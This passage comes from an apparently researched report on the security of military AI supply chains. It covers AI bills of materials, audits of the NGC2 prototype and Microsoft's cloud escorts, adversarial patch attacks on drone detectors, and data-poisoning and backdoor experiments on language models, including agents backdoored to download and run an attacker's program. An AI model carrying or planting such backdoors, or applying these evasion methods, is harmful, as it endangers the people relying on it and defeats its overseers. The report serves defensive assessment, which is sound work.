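A less drastic answer is to make suppliers document more. A bill of materials lists the components in a system. Beykou explains that for software, such a list is meant to help buyers find out sooner whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The US government recognised the value of these lists in 2021, while Britain has relied mostly on guidance and a voluntary code of practice. Beykou admits that these tools can only just cope with AI, and wants stricter requirements where the stakes are higher. Voluntary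 standards might be enough for low-risk uses, but defence procurement rules would have to extend further up the supply chain, to managed services, third-party models and the choice of data.

An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training steps to the list of software. The table below uses fictional entries to show what one might contain for the example drone. It roughly follows the layers into which Plexal and GCSCC divide an AI supply chain.

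| Part of the list | What the manufacturer records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip model, serial number, version of built-in software | Whether someone altered the chip at the factory |
| Software | Name, version and supplier of each library, including indirect ones | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| Base model | Name, version, developer, fingerprint of the file | Whether it contains a backdoor |
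| Datasets | Origin, dates, version, rules for selecting images | Whether an enemy staged any of the scenes |
| Labels | Subcontractor, instructions, error rate | Whether any of the errors were deliberate |
| Training steps | Code version, settings, order of the data | What the detector learned from them |
| Packaged detector | Fingerprint, numerical precision, test scores | How it responds to inputs outside the test |
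| Services | Cloud provider, method of delivering updates | Which of the provider's staff can log in |

The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. A depot technician can therefore compare the fingerprint of the detector on the update laptop with the one in the list, and a mismatch would show that someone had swapped the file. However, the list gives no information about how the detector behaves. If a labeller planted a backdoor before the manufacturer trained the detector, the genuine file would contain the backdoor, and its fingerprint would match on every drone in the fleet.

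Public databases record known flaws in conventional software by package and version, so identifying a component often reveals something about how it behaves. This works only in part for models. If researchers found a backdoor in the drone's public base model, an army with good component lists could find every system descended from that model within hours. It would still have to test each one, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the backdoor may not have survived.

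A bill of materials speeds up the search for affected systems once somebody has found a flaw, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues want assurance before a unit uses the system. A manufacturer could honestly write "unknown" beside the base model's training data. That entry would help an official decide how far to trust the drone, but it would not meet Khlaaf and colleagues' standard.

The list is also only as complete as the supplier is required to make it. A contract can require a supplier to name its subcontractors, announce changes to a model, keep logs and give government testers access. According to Executive Gov (2024), the Army already told developers in its guidance on generative AI to set up processes to document their sources of training data. But a developer who starts from a commercial model can document only what the model's supplier reveals.

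The Army bought its NGC2 prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). This lets the Army add new companies quickly, but any right to inspect data or subcontractors presumably has to come from the agreement itself or from separate law. Congress has started to legislate in this area, and the defence act of December 2025 has a title on AI and other new technologies, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Good terms also require a buyer who knows what to ask for, and some officials GAO interviewed about buying AI had difficulty finding technical experts to judge the bids.

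### What auditors found in weapons and command software

An auditor can check whether the protections described in a system's documents actually exist. GAO's best-known work on the subject, its 2018 review of weapon-system cybersecurity, drew on Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined, and took control of some of them with fairly simple tools. That review dealt with conventional computing and predates most of the AI now in service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) opens instead with the Pentagon's continuing struggle to deliver new technology quickly and within budget.

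The most detailed public findings on a system with AI in it come from the Army's review of the NGC2 prototype. Anduril won its contract in July 2025, and on 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, described its weaknesses in an internal memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that, according to the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what they did.

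The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as a very high risk, given how likely an adversary was to gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

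Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks, and Collins (2025) relays that the Army had resolved the concerns. Palantir's statement may well be accurate, but seven companies worked on the prototype, and the press accounts do not identify which company's component lacked which control.

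Both sides in the dispute over fast fielding can cite the memo. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that an Anduril manager told Defense One the company was "not waiting to create some sort of perfect system". On this view, an official who finds flaws in a prototype a few weeks after the contract is doing what he should. But Anduril says that by the end of the same month, soldiers had used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions in Colorado. If the flaws were still there, those soldiers were relying on a network in which an intruder could have gone unnoticed.

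The Army has since described measures that address the memo's findings fairly directly. It is introducing access controls based on the attributes of users and data, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. In August 2026, officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. They also said that during recent testing, monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it.

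These are officials' own accounts, given to a small group of invited reporters. A code scan can find a flaw in an application's code, but it would not normally find a backdoor in the weights of the model that the application runs.

GAO published an audit of NGC2 that same month, after more than a year and a half of work, but it examined user needs, schedule and cost, not whether the weaknesses were gone. GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule for equipping 11 divisions and four corps by 2032 nor an estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. Its two recommendations address those gaps. GAO also cites an Army test report that still listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as a task for future events.

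### Foreign engineers in the Pentagon's cloud

Military AI also depends on rented computers, and records can omit the people who maintain them. In July 2025, *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) revealed that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had the engineers give instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts.

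The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. An engineer who had helped develop the arrangement said the escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. The arrangement had gone on for nearly a decade, yet the Pentagon's IT agency was unaware of it until the reporters asked.

Microsoft insisted that it had disclosed the practice. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan that the company had submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. Microsoft did not mention that some of those people were foreigners, or that some worked in China. The IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, blamed the failure partly on officials who had not asked the vendor "the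 perfect question".

Kratos, an independent assessor, had also checked Microsoft's compliance. Under the government's rules, however, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. A former Microsoft employee claimed that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos vehemently denied this and pointed to its accreditation by a non-profit industry body.

Kratos also described its task as determining whether a company has documented its security controls accurately. Even an honest assessor could pass the escort system by that standard, because Microsoft did provide an escort, whether or not the escort could recognise an attack.

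The reporting quickly led to changes. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a letter of concern to the company and an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. According to ProPublica, new Pentagon requirements issued in September ban cloud suppliers from using staff in China and require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give access to. Suppliers must also log the identities of the escort and the foreign engineer, the engineer's country and every command. A law of December 2025 made the ban permanent. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of Hegseth's inquiries.

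### From a missing control to a working attack

Auditors are good at finding missing controls. Chiulli could establish without breaking into anything that NGC2 kept no user logs, and another auditor would have reached the same result. Whether an enemy could exploit the gap depends on matters that a checklist does not cover. Similarly, a count of 200 flaws in an application does not show whether an attacker could get in, because most might lie in code that no outsider can reach, or all but one might be harmless.

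A clean audit can also mislead, because an enemy can try to fool a drone by sticking a printed pattern on a truck, without breaking the drone's access rules or leaving a trace in its logs.

An audit also cannot easily establish that nobody has already exploited a gap. If a system keeps no logs, the absence of any sign of misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. Limits on access to data cause a similar problem. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the law firm Covington & Burling relied entirely on Microsoft's own business records when it investigated the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud. Microsoft cited customer privacy as the reason. The lawyers could confirm that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's storage and AI services, but they did not examine what the military had stored.

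An auditor visiting the example drone's labelling subcontractor would quickly find that there is no record of who made which labels. The auditor could recommend that the firm start keeping one, which would make the next batch of images easier to trace. To find out whether someone had planted a trigger in the last batch, engineers would have to examine the images and test the detector trained on them.

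## Laboratory experiments on systems that see and navigate

An audit of the example drone can establish who was able to alter its detector, but determining whether a pattern on the roof of a truck makes the detector miss the truck requires an experiment. Researchers have run such experiments for more than a decade, mostly on public models and civilian cars.

### How a computed change alters the output

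An evasion attack is a bounded change to a model's input that changes its output. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, describe the attacker as looking for the change that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in Δ.

Here x is an image, y is the correct answer, f is the model and δ (delta) is the change. The loss, L, grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. On the example drone, the attack succeeds if the detector's score for the truck drops below the threshold at which the software draws a box, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

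An experiment's realism depends largely on Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Many early experiments let the attacker alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, but an attacker can do this only with access to the image inside the computer. A truck crew with a printed patch can use any colour the printer can produce, but can cover only part of the truck.

Learned classifiers are vulnerable to such changes because they add up many weak clues. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, and the total falls by almost 2. Random noise that shifts each number by the same amount mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total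 by only about 0.004. Real detectors are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way. A detector can therefore do well in trials with ordinary noise and still fail against a computed change of the same size.

Training does not close the gap, because the training images cover only a tiny fraction of possible images. A model may also learn to rely on things that tend to appear near trucks, such as a certain kind of road. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Air Force, warns that models cannot reliably recognise inputs that differ from their training data. The detector would therefore usually give no warning that something was wrong.

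### Attacks designed on another model

White-box access lets an attacker calculate the most damaging change directly. The National Academies considered attacks that need such access unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But they pointed out that an attacker can design an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the target, which researchers call transfer. The example drone is exposed to transfer attacks because its base model is public.

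Wang and colleagues tested whether a patch designed against a base model also works against a fine-tuned version. Their base model was YOLOv3, a widely used public detector, with further training on overhead pictures of cars. They designed the patch against this model and fine-tuned a copy on 780 images of one side street. When they inserted the patch digitally into 63 test images, the fine-tuned detector's average score for cars fell from 0.96 to 0.36, so fine-tuning had not removed the inherited weakness. The attacker had the advantage of designing the patch on the same street images that the defender used for training. A real enemy would have to collect similar pictures from a similar height.

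Attacks transfer less reliably to a different kind of detector. Wang and colleagues also tried the patch on YOLOv11n, a model small enough for a drone's processor, and the fine-tuned version's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which patches designed against YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3. However, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed on two detectors lowered the average precision of detectors not used in the design by at least 47.1%. Average precision accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

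A manufacturer might therefore gain some protection by switching to a less common architecture. To find out how much, its engineers would have to test the new detector against patches designed on several other models.

### From digital images to printed objects

Attacks on digital images are the easiest to test and to overrate. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patches onto pictures of cars taken from about 40 metres up. They had white-box access to a YOLOv3 detector. A patch on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 6%.

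However, a patch of random colours in the same place cut it to 20%, so just covering part of the roof accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Simulated weather alone cut it to 34%. The computed patch had a clearer advantage when Woo and Lee measured the detector's scores for individual cars, which fell by an average of 73% with the computed patch and 29% with the random one.

Early attempts to carry out attacks in the physical world had mixed results. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers printed altered images and photographed them with a smartphone, which weakened the attack. Another team found that viewing angle and distance weakened it further. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on stop signs, which caused a classifier to mislabel the signs as speed limit signs. This became the standard example of a physical attack, although it required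 many photographs of the actual sign from different angles and distances.

Experiments on vehicles came next. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first physical camouflage computed to hide a vehicle from a detector, and describes such research as highly relevant to the military. According to Du and colleagues, the early vehicle studies tested their attacks in simulators and, at most, on toy cars. Scale models are still common. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, the researchers projected their patterns onto model vehicles on a white board and photographed them with a smartphone. Detection confidence clearly dropped, but a test on a board involves no haze, vibration or altitude.

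### Real cars from the air

Research on attacks against aerial detectors also began with digital tests. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a patch that reduced an aerial detector's performance by 47%, but its designers never printed it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) uses aircraft as the objects to hide.

Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests with real cars and printed patches. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector to which they had white-box access. They used three cars and two patch designs: a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and three long strips on the ground around the car. The table shows how far the detector's average score fell.

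| Scene | Frames with printed patches | Digital roof patch | Printed roof patch | Printed strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, from a building, 40 m | 4,699 | 71% | 66% to 80% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, from a drone, 60 m | 1,084 | 88% | 25% to 79% | Not tested |

Seen from the building, the printed roof patch worked about as well as the digital one. Seen from the drone, it was much less effective, lowering the three cars' scores by roughly 51% on average. It had the least effect on a white car in sunlight, whose score fell by only a quarter. If that car had scored 0.9 without a patch, it would have scored about 0.67 with one, and the software would still have drawn the box.

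The strips did better than the roof patch on screen, with a fall of 81%, but worse on the street. A roof patch moves with the car, but Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips, or a change in viewpoint, disturb the strips' position relative to the car.

The test was smaller than the number of frames suggests. At 25 frames a second, the drone footage with patches lasted about 43 seconds and the street footage just over three minutes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it is more reasonable to count eleven trials, one for each combination of car, patch, place, light and motion in the results. Du and colleagues could not test every combination because of the cost of flights and the need for aviation approval. They also did not print a random pattern for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the effect came from covering the roof.

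The detector was also a fairly easy target, because Du and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on the scenes where they tested it. Wang and colleagues repeated the printed-patch test in the same street setting with two detectors, one fine-tuned on local scenes and one not. The patch lowered the average score from 0.96 to 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector and from 0.83 to 0.01 for the other. Both lowered averages are too low for a detection, but the fine-tuned detector's scores varied widely, so it would still have found the car some of the time.

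### Infrared and radar

A printed pattern may have no effect on the example drone's thermal camera, which records heat rather than colour. An attacker has to change the apparent temperature of parts of the target. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that early attacks used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply, and that later ones used insulating material. It argues that existing methods do not fully meet three practical requirements: working on many different targets, being feasible with real materials, and surviving bending and movement.

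Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, hid people on foot from an infrared detector with a specially shaped patch of heat-blocking material. In physical tests at distances over 25 metres, the attack succeeded more than 88% of the time at a detection threshold of 0.5. This result may not carry over to a truck with a hot engine filmed from above.

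Many cameras record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected it onto traffic signs to change how a classifier classified them. This could affect a ground vehicle that steers by signs. The equipment cost less than $50 and took a few tens of seconds to set up. The researchers also built a method to detect the attack, and it achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

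The evidence for radar comes from simulation. Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. These images are hard for people to read, so users depend more on software to identify what they show. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) studied attacks with corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong echo, in *SAIPAS*. The US Air Force's research office funded the work, and the image data came from DARPA and the Air Force's laboratory.

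With white-box access, four reflectors in computed positions on and around a simulated vehicle made the software misidentify it in 69.1% of cases, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. Four reflectors in random positions, facing the same four quarters, achieved only 7.4%, while eight in computed positions achieved 82.2%. If the attacker knew the direction exactly, the rate rose to 99.2%, which shows how much assuming this knowledge raised the success rates in earlier studies. Reflectors placed to fool one model fooled another in 76.9% of cases, a higher rate than against the original model, but a third model resisted most attacks.

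Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on synthetic aperture radar. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes that the crew places every reflector precisely. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, the crew may have to adjust them all. The attack changes the software's label for the vehicle but does not hide the vehicle, so an analyst who cares only that something large and metallic is parked there would still have that information.

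### Defences and their price

Wang and colleagues compared several defences on the side-street images. One compresses each image to try to destroy the patch's pattern. Another searches for patches and masks them, and a third averages the detector's output over many noisy copies of the image. None raised the average score above 0.48 against the transferred patch. When the attacker knew the fine-tuned detector, the scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, although the attacker had not adapted the patch to the added defence. In one image, the search found and masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch.

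Their own method, ARMOR, blacks out the background in some of the training images, so that the detector learns from the cars and not from the road, and puts patches of random colours on the cars. The table gives average scores for three versions of YOLOv3.

| Test | No local training | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, digital patch designed on the base model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
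| Side street, digital patch designed against this detector | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Side street, printed patch designed on the base model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone, digital patch designed against this detector | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch designed on the base model | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

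On the street, ARMOR lowers the score for unpatched cars by 0.04. For moving toy cars, which blur in the picture, it lowers the score by 0.30 compared with fine-tuning alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR makes the detector depend on the appearance of the cars themselves, which blur alters. A unit that mostly targets moving vehicles could therefore miss more of them with ARMOR than without it, depending on how often the enemy uses patches.

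ARMOR also protects less well when an attacker keeps trying new variations. Wang and colleagues tested five variations of their own attack, and the best one lowered ARMOR's average score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. A well-funded enemy would be able to try more than five. The method's inventors also made this comparison themselves, so an independent team should repeat it.

Other defences have greater drawbacks. Adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks computed against it, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20%, and one version for object detectors reduced average precision by 36%. Wang and colleagues found adversarial training highly unstable with so few images. Some methods come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but one of them, the averaging defence, needs thousands of runs of the detector for every frame, and a small drone's processor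 could hardly keep up.

The National Academies found in 2023 that more robust models often perform worse, and that nobody understood this trade-off well, even on standard test data. They added that defences designed for known attacks do not work on new ones. ARMOR is better in one respect than that finding would suggest, because its training includes no computed attacks.

Arif recommends in The Forge that forces use different, independent sensors so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. Whether the example drone's two cameras help depends on how its software combines them. To hide a truck, the enemy has to fool both cameras if the software draws a box when either one finds the truck, but only one if the software requires both to agree.

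### Why not just use a net?

An army can already hide a truck with nets, paint or smoke, put out decoys, or jam a drone's radio link. The *Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack* calls the camouflage net the conventional answer to aerial surveillance. A net works without any knowledge of the detector, and it hides the truck from people as well as from software. A sheet printed with a bright computed pattern might fool the detector but attract the attention of anyone watching the video. One could argue, then, that computed patterns are mainly of academic interest and that military testers should spend their money on conventional methods such as smoke.

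The experiments partly support this objection. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern caused much of the drop in average precision, and simulated weather also lowered it considerably. Neither Du and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the computed patch with a net or a plain sheet over a real car.

When researchers compared otherwise similar attacks, however, the computed ones worked better. Woo and Lee tested random and computed patches of the same size and in the same position, and only the computed patch reduced precision to 6%. In the radar simulation, computed positions made the same number of reflectors about nine times as effective.

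An enemy can also combine the two approaches. Suppose a jammer cuts the example drone's video link, so that the drone has to rely on its detector to find the truck. Nobody is watching the video any more, so it no longer matters that a person would notice the bright sheet on the roof. A crew could also print a computed pattern on the net itself, so that the net hides the truck from people and the pattern fools the detector. An enemy with access to the public base model can also improve the old methods by testing which of its nets and decoys fool the model before sending any to the front. The National Academies treat camouflage, concealment and deception as attacks on an AI system that remain possible even when its cyber defences hold.

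It therefore makes sense to test the example drone against a tarpaulin, a net and smoke first, because they are cheap and any enemy has them. If the detector fails against a tarpaulin, the army will learn little more of use from testing a computed patch.

### What a battlefield changes

In these experiments, the researchers chose the street, the height, the camera and the cars. Wang and colleagues left out cars and patches that were partly hidden. Du and colleagues printed their patches on coated paper and did not test them with cars that had been driven through mud or parked under trees. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the usual test conditions as under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, and notes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

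Most of these differences make an attack harder, but some make it easier. Smoke, dust and a damaged lens lower the detector's score before the enemy does anything, and a truck that scores 0.6 is easier to hide than one that scores 0.96. The car detectors in these tests also worked in daylight over ordinary streets, while a military detector may have to find a vehicle whose crew is already trying to hide it.

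Most of the results are averages over single frames, whereas a drone may film a truck for a minute. If a patch hid the truck in 95% of frames, the detector would still find it in about 75 frames a minute with a camera running at 25 frames a second. Whether the operator is alerted depends on the software that tracks objects from one frame to the next, which may discard brief detections as false alarms.

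None of these tests includes an operator, and the National Academies found that the effect of such attacks on people who work with AI was not well understood.

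## Laboratory experiments on training data and language models

An enemy who can access the training data can build a weakness into a detector beforehand, whereas a truck crew with a printed patch has to fool one trained on untampered data. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a classifier trained on doctored images classified stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they carried a yellow square. The square would not have had this effect on a classifier trained without those images.

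Suppose a dishonest labeller at the example drone's subcontractor draws a box round every truck except those with a white stripe across the bonnet. Training adjusts the detector's weights to match its output to the labels as closely as possible, and the closest match comes from learning both to box trucks and to leave out striped ones. The enemy can then paint stripes on its trucks without computing a pattern or obtaining a copy of the detector.

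### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Before the army accepts the drone, testers might run the detector on 10,000 new images. If none of them contains the trigger, a striped truck, the detector scores as well as one that has not been tampered with. If one does, the score falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice among the detector's ordinary mistakes. Testing on 100,000 images would not help unless some of them contained the trigger.

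Testers can't try every possible trigger either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Poisoning that makes a model perform worse without a trigger is easier to catch, provided the test covers the conditions in which it performs worse.

### The 250-document experiment

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a British government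 body) and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each consisted of a snippet of normal text, a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a stretch of random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

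The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

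Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The study did not test detectors, but if they behave the same way, the drone's manufacturer could not make up for a bad batch of labels by adding good ones.

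The gibberish backdoor was harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. This limits how far the result applies to military use. An officer whose summary turned into random words would notice at once and stop using the tool. Losing the tool at a critical moment could still do harm, but an enemy who wants the officer to believe something false needs fluent, plausible output. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant, and that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 250-document figure in a threat model for the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

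### Getting text into a training set

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, investigated two ways of doing this. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who takes over an expired address can change what later users of the list download. Other datasets include periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. If an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, the dataset keeps the edit even if volunteers soon remove it. Carlini and colleagues also proposed inexpensive defences.

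Wikipedia makes up only a small part of a modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment under an article elsewhere on the web would reach the training data. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a public web archive and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%.

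At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, which automated commenting software could do. Online advertisements did not work at all, because their text does not appear in the plain text that developers extract. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact. The attack in the 250-document experiment may therefore be easier to filter out than well-written false claims.

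None of these experiments used a military dataset. They are relevant to the public models that military developers start from, not to images that a manufacturer collects itself and has labelled. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of attacks through the web.

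### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, the developer trains a model further to follow instructions before supplying it to a military customer, who may then fine-tune it again. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic versions of these steps.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's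 own requests would supply. A military equivalent of this second trigger might be a folder name that only one headquarters uses.

In the largest model, the file path triggered the attack on 92.7% of test prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the 92.7% score is compatible with a success rate as low as 8% on a single try. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in service meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have detected the poisoning.

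The attacker needed far more than 250 documents for this. With documents as long as those the researchers used, 0.1% of the training data is about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, the attacker would have to comment on nearly 400 million pages. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer documents.

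Other experiments suggest that later training removes much of the damage. Graf and colleagues gave their models a preference for one company over a rival, and clean instruction training removed most of it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

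| Experiment | What the poison taught | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Run a command after a file path | Instructions, preferences, practice on tasks | Success on 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Run a command after a rare string | The same | Success on 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Graf and colleagues | Prefer one company, without a trigger | Instructions | About 40% of the effect in the smallest model, under 15% in larger ones |
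| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Answer harmful requests after a phrase | Preferences | No visible effect of the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch from English to German after a trigger | More pretraining | An effect that slowly weakened |

Hu and colleagues' attack was stronger on larger models, but in Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison's effect.

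The disagreement may come from what the clean data covers. Hu and colleagues and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* took their preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Those examples directly counter a backdoor that makes a model answer such requests. They have little to do with a backdoor that makes a model type a command after seeing a folder name, so training on them may not remove it. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two set-ups. If it is right, an army that fine-tunes a commercial model to summarise reports should not expect this to remove an unrelated backdoor.

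### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer could also search the model itself for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one. A real trigger tends to capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly.

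Microsoft's researchers tried the scanner on 47 poisoned models, according to AI News (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the other six poisoned models, whose backdoor made them write insecure code and so had no fixed output. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

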